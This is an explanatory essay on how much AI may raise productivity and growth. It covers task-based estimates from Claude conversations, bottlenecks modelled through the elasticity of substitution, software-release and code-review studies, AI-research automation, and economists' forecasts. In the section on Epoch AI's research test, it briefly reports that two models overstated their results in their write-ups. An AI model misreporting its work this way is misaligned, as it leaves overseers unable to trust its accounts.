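Those estimates depend on judgements about what AI could do. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, can also see what people use it for. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed for the work without AI, and how long the person took with it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and put the time saved at about 80%.

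They then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks. Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time, for example that programmers spend 23% writing and maintaining code. Each task's weight was its share of the worker's time multiplied by the occupation's share of all American wages. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations added nothing to the total. The total was 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years, which would double the recent rate. On the same measure, Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about 1.2 points. Anthropic attributes 19% of the gain to software developers and very little to restaurants, construction or retail.

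A simplified economy gives almost the same answer. Suppose that 11% of working hours in every job become five times as productive and the rest don't change. The method counts each speed-up by its natural logarithm, which is 1.61 for a factor of five. Multiplying 1.61 by 11% gives 0.18 over ten years, or 1.8 percentage points a year.

Using the logarithm makes the estimated gain larger. Doing 11 hours of work in every 100 five times faster saves about nine hours. If people spend those nine hours doing more of the whole job, output rises by about 10%, but the method gives a rise of about 20%. This is because taking logarithms is equivalent to setting σ at 1, which lets the fast tasks partly replace the slow ones. The estimate of 1.8 points is therefore already based on the assumption that bottlenecks are mild.

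The time estimates are also uncertain. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software jobs for which developers had recorded the actual time. The rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own, where 1 would be perfect. That test covers only how long work takes people without AI, and the method also needs to know how long it takes with AI. Controlled trials of AI tools have mostly found time savings of 14% to 56%, and sometimes a loss. Claude's estimate of an 80% saving leaves out any time people spend checking or correcting the work after the conversation ends. If the true saving were 40%, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.6, a larger reduction than any correction for bottlenecks that Anthropic has published.

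### Failed tasks and slow tasks

Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report, by Appel, Massenkoff and McCrory, repeated the estimate in January 2026 using a million conversations from Claude's chat service and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples gave 1.8 points again. The researchers then multiplied each task's saving by the probability that Claude had completed the task successfully, as judged by Claude. That probability was 66% in the chat data for tasks needing a college education and 70% for the simplest tasks. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for the API.

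Next they treated the tasks within each job as complements. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom. They combined the tasks in each job with the CES function, weighted by working time, and then added up the jobs as before.

| σ between tasks in a job | Chat | API | Chat, allowing for failures | API, allowing for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
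| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | not given | not given |

At σ = ½, bottlenecks within jobs remove half of the gain in the chat data and more than half in the API data. Businesses use the API for a narrower set of tasks, so more of each job stays slow. Few other studies explicitly estimate how much bottlenecks reduce the gain.

The corrections for failures and complementarity overlap. Without complementarity, allowing for failures takes 0.6 points off the chat estimate. With σ = ½, it takes off only 0.1, because the speed of the fast tasks matters less when slow tasks limit the job. A forecaster who applied separate, equally large discounts for unreliable AI and bottlenecks would count part of the loss twice.

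For the same reason, better AI would add little at σ = ½ if people kept using it for the same tasks. In the simplified economy, making the 11% of hours infinitely productive, instead of five times as productive, would raise the gain only from 0.9 to 1.2 points a year. Larger gains would require using AI for more of the work.

Estimating how much work AI already covers requires judgement. A sample of a million conversations includes rare tasks that the smaller sample missed, so the researchers had to decide how many times a task must appear to count. They chose at least 200 because that cut-off reproduced the original estimate of 1.8 points, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. A cut-off of 15 would have given about 5 points, and applying σ = ½ to that figure in the simplified economy would still leave almost 3. The lower cut-off is probably too generous, since the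 method assumes that everyone who does a task will save as much time as the few people who have already used AI for it. Still, the choice of cut-off changes the estimate more than moving σ from 1 to ½ does.

All of these figures assume AI stays at its late-2025 level for ten years. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users bring Claude more valuable tasks and succeed more often, so failures should reduce the gains less as people learn. Anthropic's next calculation of economy-wide effects, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), starts with an assumed path for AI's abilities and works out its effects on output, wages and unemployment by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that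 in this scenario AI does 4% of tasks by 2030, a share close to Acemoglu's, and GDP is 1.6% larger as a result. In the most extreme scenario, growth is faster than any in economic history, according to Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. The range comes mostly from what the user assumes about AI, so the model doesn't provide a better estimate than the 2025 one.

### How economists estimate σ

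Anthropic used σ = ½ as an example and did not estimate it. Most published estimates of σ are for capital and labour. Economists infer them from how firms respond when wages change relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms use 5% more machinery per worker, σ is about ½. Knoblach and co-authors, who combined the results of many American studies, put it between 0.45 and 0.87. Young's estimates are 0.4 to 0.5.

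The estimates differ partly because studies cover different lengths of time and different shares of the economy. A factory can change its machines over twenty years but not within one, so long-run estimates tend to be higher. Estimates for a whole economy also include the effect of customers switching to products that need less labour, which a study of one industry leaves out.

Changing technology is a harder problem for estimating σ. Suppose wages rise by 2% a year relative to the cost of machines, and machinery per worker also rises by 2% a year. If nothing else changed, σ would be 1. But if new technology made each worker 2% more effective every year, every value of σ would fit the figures equally well. Economists therefore have to assume something about technology before they can estimate σ. Much of American history looks roughly like this example.

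The bottleneck argument depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which even a perfect estimate of substitution between capital and labour would not measure. Jones and Tonetti, defending their lower figure, argue that such an estimate also reflects firms switching tasks from people to machines. When wages rise, a laundry might run its washing machines more or buy a machine that folds. Its accounts would show capital replacing labour in both cases, but a load would still need both washing and folding.

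*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) measures another kind of substitution, between AI and online freelancers. It tracks the spending of thousands of companies from 2021 to 2025 to see whether they replaced freelancers with AI and how much they saved. An AI system may be an almost perfect substitute for a freelancer in writing a product description, even though the description can't substitute for the product.

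The simplified economy shows how much the choice of σ matters. Each figure is the extra growth in labour productivity, in percentage points a year, when 11% of hours become five times as productive.

| σ between tasks in a job | Workers keep the same hours on each task | Workers move saved hours to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
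| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.87 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Anthropic's formula corresponds to the middle column. It keeps each task's hours fixed, so a home inspector who writes reports five times faster would produce five times as many reports and inspect no more homes. Real inspectors would presumably use the time saved to visit more homes. If workers can move hours between tasks, the gain stays at about half the baseline even when tasks are perfect complements. Anthropic's correction at σ = ½ is therefore closer to a worst case than to a central estimate, at least for bottlenecks within jobs.

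### Barnett's estimate for remote work

All the calculations so far concern AI that helps with a modest part of the economy. Matthew Barnett's 2025 paper for Epoch AI, *Consequences of automating remote work*, considers AI that can do everything a person can do from home with a computer. Barnett used GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET and found that 34% could be done remotely. Few jobs consist entirely of such tasks, and the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations.

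Barnett then estimated σ between remote and non-remote work, using the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. About a third of American workers suddenly began to work from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett argued that GDP would have fallen much more if in-person work were a severe bottleneck. Fitting the CES function to the data gave σ = 12.9, but Barnett advised readers not to rely on this figure. Barnett also used σ between skilled and unskilled workers as a guide. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found values mostly between 1 and 3, and perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias toward low estimates.

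The calculation assumes that AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the people displaced move to in-person work. With σ = ½, which Barnett regards as a pessimistic limit, GDP roughly doubles. With σ = 10, it rises more than tenfold, and Barnett thinks this more likely. The formula actually gives about a 30-fold rise for 100 times as many remote workers and a 300-fold rise for 1,000 times as many. A 30-fold rise within ten years would mean average growth of 40% a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth. With σ = 0.3, GDP rises by only 50% in total.

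The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ. The tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, so we can infer little from them about the tasks that stayed in person. Government spending also supported incomes while people stayed at home. Barnett acknowledges that a great deal of office work might always have been possible to do remotely, and argues that automating remote work would still have a very large effect, though the size would differ. If 60% of work were remote and σ were ½, output would rise about 4.4-fold, or 16% a year over a decade.

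A deeper objection is that even if σ is high today, it can fall as changes get larger, because an elasticity describes how people respond to modest changes. During the pandemic, many shoppers switched from stores to websites, which makes remote and in-person work look like easy substitutes. But suppose packing and delivery account for a quarter of the work behind an online order. If AI did the rest at no cost, and everyone in retail moved into packing and delivery, the industry could fill at most four times as many orders. Nearly all the remaining cost would then be in packing and delivery, for which software is a very poor substitute. That would matter more than customers' willingness to switch between stores and websites, which mattered most before AI.

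Economists who model production in stages use very different elasticities for different stages. The main version of Baqaee and Farhi's model uses 0.9 for consumers choosing between industries' products, 0.5 between a firm's own labour and capital and the supplies it buys, and 0.001 between one supply and another. With values like these, the economy could look flexible at first and become rigid as cheap digital work spread through it. The severity of this effect depends on how much in-person work remains in the most digital products. If only 1% of the work behind an online order were physical, the limit in the retail example would still allow a hundredfold increase. We can't infer the amount of in-person work that remains from σ measured during the pandemic.

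### What the lists leave out

A task list records what people do at work, so it misses constraints that nobody is paid for. The total gives no weight to the time wheat takes to ripen, a patient's five-year wait for a trial result, or the time a licence application waits for an official. Of the seven kinds of bottleneck on Clancy's list, only physical work and a preference for human service show up reliably as tasks that AI doesn't speed up. The method even counts zero-sum contests as gains, because when rival advertisers both write more advertisements per hour, it treats both as more productive.

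The estimates also mostly omit constraints between jobs. Anthropic treats tasks within a job as complements, but in its estimate a faster architect adds to the total even if builders and planning officers don't keep up. Anthropic also notes that formal task descriptions omit relationships, unwritten knowledge and judgement, and cites a trial in which AI did not save software developers any time on complete features. The unlisted parts of a job may be the slow ones. Omitting them assigns all of the worker's time to the listed tasks, which makes AI's share of the job look larger than it is.

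Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI had so far contributed little to American productivity growth, and that the recent improvement probably had other causes. But most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, so this finding doesn't contradict estimates that assume every firm has adopted it.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. O*NET describes existing jobs, so an AI that made a new treatment or machine possible would add nothing to the total until someone had a job producing it. The method also assumes that firms stay organised as they are, although factories gained most from electricity after their owners rebuilt them. It also treats a scientist's hour like any other. If AI halves the time a chemist needs to find a better battery, the calculation counts half of the chemist's wages for that work as a benefit but omits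 the value of the battery itself.

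## What happens between faster tasks and finished output

Estimates based on task data assume that time saved on a task turns into extra output. Software is the best place to check this, because programmers adopted AI early and GitHub, where many of them store and share code, records their work from the first line to the finished program.

### From a line of code to a program people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used those records to follow more than 100,000 developers who had started using one of three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and test code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on an assigned task and return finished work.

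Code passes through several stages before anyone can use it. Developers group related changes into a commit, open a pull request so colleagues can check the commits, and eventually publish a numbered release. The table gives the increase at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted a tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
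| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% (first two tools) |

Developers often adopt a tool at the start of a busy spell, which could make any tool seem to raise output. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI in private. They also ran the same test on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run on any machine. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from developers adopting Docker when they were busy, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain. The data cover only public projects, though, so they miss most of the software that companies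 write for themselves.

The percentages give every developer equal weight, and the least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% for the least active quarter but 62% for the most active quarter, who made about three-quarters of all commits. Weighting by commits would lower the average gain from 109% to about 70%.

Software still needs users after it is released. About 100,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000, while the number of new apps on Google's app store recovered only part of an earlier decline. Yet in all three stores, the total downloads or ratings that each month's new releases received in their first three months did not rise.

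Demirer and colleagues also doubt that users gained from a wider choice of niche apps, because the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. This is weaker evidence than the flat total, because if launches doubled while the share of apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that reached ten would still rise by a third. The flat total means that either most of the extra apps are poor or people have limited time and attention for new ones. If attention is the limit, new apps mostly take users from one another, as the rival advertisers on Clancy's list do.

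### How much of the process is coding?

Amdahl's law also works in reverse, so the speed-ups of one part and of the whole job together reveal how large that part was:

share of the original time = (1 − 1/speed-up of the whole) / (1 − 1/speed-up of the part)

The headline figures are a 2.8-fold rise in commits and a 1.3-fold rise in releases. If the steps are strictly serial and commits measure how fast people code, coding took up (1 − 1/1.3)/(1 − 1/2.8), or 36%, of the original process. But only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Without them, commits rose 2.45-fold and releases 1.305-fold, which puts coding's share at 39%. Given the sampling error in the release figures alone, the share could be anywhere from about 29% to 48%.

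If coding's share is 39%, instant coding would raise releases by at most 65%. The 30% rise so far is also a level effect. It works out to about 8% a year over the three and a half years from the launch of GitHub's autocomplete tool in mid-2022 to the end of 2025, and it is for people who adopted AI in one of the industries it suits best.

The calculation has a problem, however. In a strictly serial process with a fixed number of commits per release, commits and releases would rise by the same percentage, because developers would move their saved time to the later stages until those stages kept up. Instead, commits rose much faster than releases, and there are now about 1.9 times as many commits per release as before. Some of the extra commits may be waiting for release, or may matter less than commits used to. Releases may also have become larger, in which case counting them misses part of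 the gain. For example, a team might still publish one update a month but include twice as many improvements in each.

Several other things could explain the gap without any bottleneck in the work itself:

- The release figures leave out anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, which excludes about seven in eight developers. Someone who used AI to finish a first program doesn't count.
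- Releases take time. The effect on them built up gradually after adoption, and might have kept growing after week 30.
- Many people who write public code are volunteers, who may have spent the time they saved on something else.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a different model. At each stage, a CES function combines the previous stage's output with a fixed amount of human effort. They fitted the function's two parameters to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25. This is unusually direct evidence on a quantity that most studies infer from capital and labour, and it is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. But the estimate rests on five data points, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. A σ for the steps between code and a release also need not apply to the whole economy, where people can buy other things instead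 of software.

In that model, unlimited commits would raise releases by only 20%, compared with 65% in the serial calculation. Reallocation is again the main reason for the difference, because the serial calculation lets developers shift the time they save to checking and publishing. The measured increase of 30% is already above the model's limit. That could be sampling error, but agents may also be helping people with later stages as well as with writing code.

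### When reviewers cannot keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how speeding up one stage of work affects the next inside a single company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, using AI tools with no spending limit. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

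AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted the tools with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026 and may have had other causes. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, though they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

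Developers also chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and their firm was more enthusiastic about it than most, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for the industry. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The bottleneck moved to review. The firm produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share checked by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

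These figures give a rough idea of how much strict review would have held the firm back. The number of reviews with written comments rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7). If the company had still required such comments on 39% of pull requests, that many reviews would have been enough for only 1.7 times the old volume of pull requests, instead of 3.1 times. Relaxing the standard therefore allowed nearly twice as much code through.

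The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. However, reversals would not reveal code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to repair next year. The study also measured merged code, not whether the firm's customers got twice as much useful software.

Human review seemed essential, but within ten months the company was doing much less of it for each piece of code. That speed is important for the many-small-bottlenecks argument, although a firm can make such a choice only about its own habits, not about a legal requirement or the time a patient takes to recover. Old code also limited the gains. AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. An established company has a lot of old code, so it may gain less than tests on new projects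 suggest.

### Research on AI itself

The same question matters even more for AI research, where faster work could improve AI and so speed up automation everywhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that researchers gave the company's agents and that would have taken a person two to four hours. The agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, compared with 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

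Some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Longer tasks still needed supervision. In figures OpenAI published in early September, people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

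For a generous estimate of how much these success rates could speed up a whole project, suppose it consists of equally long tasks done one after another, agents take no time, and people do every task the agents fail at. At a success rate of 23%, people still do 77% of the work, so the project runs 1.3 times as fast. At 46%, it runs 1.9 times as fast.

When automation works better on some tasks than others, the less automated tasks take up a larger share of people's time. If half of the project is monitoring and half is writing serving code, and people still have to do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the serving code, the project runs 2.1 times as fast. Serving code then takes up 78% of their time instead of 50%. Fully automating the monitoring would raise the speed-up only to 2.7, while fully automating the serving code would raise it to 9.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone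 on the road to self-improving AI* likewise reports that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress at OpenAI as they fill more of its researchers' working day.

The calculation is generous because people also have to check the agents' work, and because researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail. The trend is also harder to interpret because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. That would hold the success rate down even while agents took over more of the research.

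Choosing what to try in research may be harder to automate than any of these tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

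The 15% result covers only one technique, so it is not an estimate of how much AI research machines can do. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better without matching the human result, but they had already been exposed to the technique, and recalling an idea is easier than coming up with it. The low score is still informative because these models are very good at programming. If each project needs one good idea and hundreds of hours of coding, a shortage of ideas could leave most of the coding speed unused. Alternatively, faster coding might let researchers test so many mediocre ideas that they find good ones by elimination. The test gives some evidence against that, since the models ran many experiments and still fell far short.

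Ordinary office work has a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None met the standard the organisation expects of employees, although two led its general index of AI ability. A model that falls short can still be useful, because a person can finish a draft that is nearly good enough, but the work still requires that person.

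### Waiting for patients and for permission

In medicine, some stages take a fixed time no matter how good the earlier work was. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that it had begun the final stage of human testing for rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. The company calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

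A fixed wait need not lower the growth rate. Suppose the number of good drugs entering final trials rose by 30% a year and each trial took three and a half years. Once the first trials ended, approvals would also rise by 30% a year, though there would be only about 40% as many at any time as if trials were instant. The wait would lower the growth rate only if trials ran short of patients or hospitals, or if each new drug depended on the results of the last one. The wait matters more to a forecast with a deadline. A drug that entered its final trial seven years into a ten-year boom would reach patients only after the boom was over.

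Other delays come from rules, which governments can relax. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026), a physician must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they take effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

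With these stages, the AI's prescriptions take little of doctors' time, so that time no longer strictly limits how many it can write. If the weekly sample were 5% of prescriptions, for instance, doctors would review 975 of the first 10,000, and only the first 100 would have to wait for that review. But the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, for one condition, in one state. Utah has already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, which suggests that permission can spread from drug to drug. Each extension needs its own decision, though, and one serious mistake could stop or reverse the process. How long it would take to extend permission to all of medicine depends on how many such pilots run at once, which can't be inferred from a single pilot.

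In Utah, as in the software company's code review, people check everything at first and then less and less as the AI proves reliable. The company acted in months because it bore most of the risk itself. Clancy lists regulation as one kind of bottleneck, but officials seem likely to relax rules much sooner when they can do so gradually, using evidence that builds up quickly, than when they need years of data on patients.

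### Are the gaps closing?

Newer coding tools also help with the stages after writing code. Demirer and colleagues used their model of autocomplete to predict the gains from interactive agents if those agents, like autocomplete, only made writing code faster. The actual gains in files, commits and pull requests were all larger than predicted. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they can prepare a whole pull request themselves.

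Releases show less sign of change. Commits rose 36% and releases 10% with autocomplete, while commits rose 109% and releases 20% with interactive agents. An unchanged bottleneck would produce much the same apparent widening of the gap, because each further speedup of an already fast stage saves less time. The serial calculation gives a coding share of 35% for autocomplete and 32% for interactive agents, which is no real difference given the errors in both estimates.

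Later data can test this calculation. If coding was 39% of the process and nothing else improves, releases should be 46% above their old level when coding is five times as fast, 55% above at ten times, and never more than 65% above. A larger rise would mean AI had started to speed up the later stages, or coding was a larger share than the first measurements implied. If releases stayed near 30% above their old level while coding became much faster, the bottleneck would be tighter than the serial calculation suggests.

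Repeating the measurements will not be easy, because fewer and fewer people work without AI. After the last model release in their study, He and colleagues could find only 36 developers at the company who were working without AI. Matching developers with others from a year earlier avoids the problem for a while, but soon the earlier group will have been using agents too, and the comparison will measure one year's improvement rather than AI's whole effect.

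The two software studies differ on what drives the gains. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Anthropic's coding agent on its earliest users jumped when a better model came out. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers used AI more, but it found no clear extra gain for AI users after any new model. Gains from better models could continue for as long as models improve, while gains from practice should level off once people have learned to use the tools.

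OpenAI's two success rates for AI research leave even more room for interpretation. If the success rate kept rising by 23 percentage points every seven months, it would reach 90% in a little over a year. If the failure rate instead kept falling by the same proportion as it did from 77% to 54%, the success rate would take nearly three years to reach 90%. A third and fourth measurement would help distinguish these paths, provided OpenAI kept the mix of tasks constant and kept publishing the results. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

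Even good repeated measurements can only track bottlenecks that people have already run into. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* sets out a plan to repeat its evaluations regularly to see how fast agents overcome their lack of creativity and judgement. It predicts that limits on computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments could then slow progress, as could bottlenecks that nobody has recognised because they aren't slowing anything yet. Code review was once an unrecognised bottleneck of this kind, since few software firms worried about a shortage of reviewers while writing the code took most of the time. A forecaster can therefore learn more from the time between one bottleneck easing and the next one slowing progress than from the size of the gap on any single date.

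## What economists and forecasters predict

Forecasters have to estimate growth without a full list of bottlenecks, so their forecasts may reflect constraints that nobody has counted. The most detailed forecasts are in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or by 3.5% if AI progresses rapidly.

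### Three versions of 2030

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, finishes years of research in days, weeks or months, and manages companies as well as highly competent chief executives. Robots can navigate any home, wash the dishes and repair the plumbing.

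Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario an average of 16%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

The rapid scenario largely removes two obstacles on Clancy's list, because its robots can do physical work and its machines have learned trades for which data are scarce. The remaining obstacles are waiting times, materials, regulation, customers' preference for dealing with people, and zero-sum contests. A growth forecast for this scenario therefore depends mostly on how much the forecaster expects these to limit growth and how quickly they expect firms to adopt AI.

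### Medians and tails

Each respondent gave a best guess for growth, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The table gives each group's median answers for average American growth in 2045–49, with the low and high figures in brackets. "All scenarios" means the respondent's overall forecast.

| Group | All scenarios | Rapid scenario | Middle half of best guesses, rapid scenario | Chance of growth above 10%, all scenarios | Chance of growth above 10%, rapid scenario |
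|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 3.0 to 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 3.1 to 10.0% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) | 2.6 to 5.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 3.0% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) | 3.1 to 7.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

Economists' median forecasts for the other two scenarios were 2.0% (slow) and 2.8% (moderate). For 2025–29, every group's median was about 2.5% overall and between 3.3% and 3.7% in the rapid scenario. American growth averaged 4.1% from 1951 to 1973, so even the higher figures have precedents. The AI experts disagreed most among themselves. In the rapid scenario, a quarter expected growth of at least 10% in the late 2040s, while another quarter expected 3.1% or less.

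The last two columns come from bell curves that Karger and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three figures and then averaged. These columns probably understate the chance of extreme growth. An economist who gave explosive growth a 9% chance could submit the same three figures as one who thought it impossible, and the bell curve would assign it almost no probability for both. But the answers rule out higher probabilities for most economists, because even in the rapid scenario, three-quarters of them gave a high figure of 10% growth or less.

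The sample may also overrepresent cautious forecasters. The researchers invited more than 2,000 AI industry professionals (some possibly counted twice), and 30 completed the survey. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), by one of the superforecasters who took part, suggests that perhaps only employees who saw little effect from AI were willing to spend time on the survey. This is a guess, but the low response rate makes it hard to dismiss. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited. Correcting for experience and region lowered their rapid-scenario forecast from 4.0% to 3.5%.

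### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham concluded in a 2025 review of growth forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the total variation in the forecasts into four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2045–49, the parts were:

- 75% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
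- 19% from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario
- 5% from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are

If we leave out individual uncertainty and count only disagreement, about 98% of it concerns AI's economic effects.

That figure depends heavily on the economists' shared belief that rapid AI progress would not change growth much. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If an economist at 7% and another at 20% both expected growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.15 percentage points. If both expected 30% growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 3.7 points. In an example the researchers invented to explain their method,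 two forecasters expect 6% and 8% growth in the rapid scenario, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variation.

So the result is about disagreement among people who mostly doubt that even very capable AI would transform growth. It is weaker evidence about why they disagree with someone who expects explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different AI capabilities when given the same scenario, in which case some disagreement about capabilities would look like disagreement about economics. They think this effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the rapid scenario did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks than in robotics.

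About 23% of the economists expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–29 if AI progress was rapid. In that scenario, their median forecast was that 47% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with the other economists' median forecast of 58% and the current share of about 62%. This minority apparently expected AI to replace workers, as most theories of explosive growth require. The majority's forecasts look more like what one would expect from a useful tool, such as the personal computer.

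### The reasons they gave

Economists who predicted impressive AI but modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One economist noted that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, though firms would still have to reorganise and deal with regulation. Another wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first".

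Their forecasts of AI use fit this explanation. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. If machines fully automated 62% of work in 25 years and the displaced workers moved to the remaining work, the earlier formula would give a fourfold rise in output at σ = ⅓, or about 6% growth a year from automation alone. A forecast of 3.5% therefore implies that AI mostly assists workers rather than replacing them, or that many displaced workers stop working.

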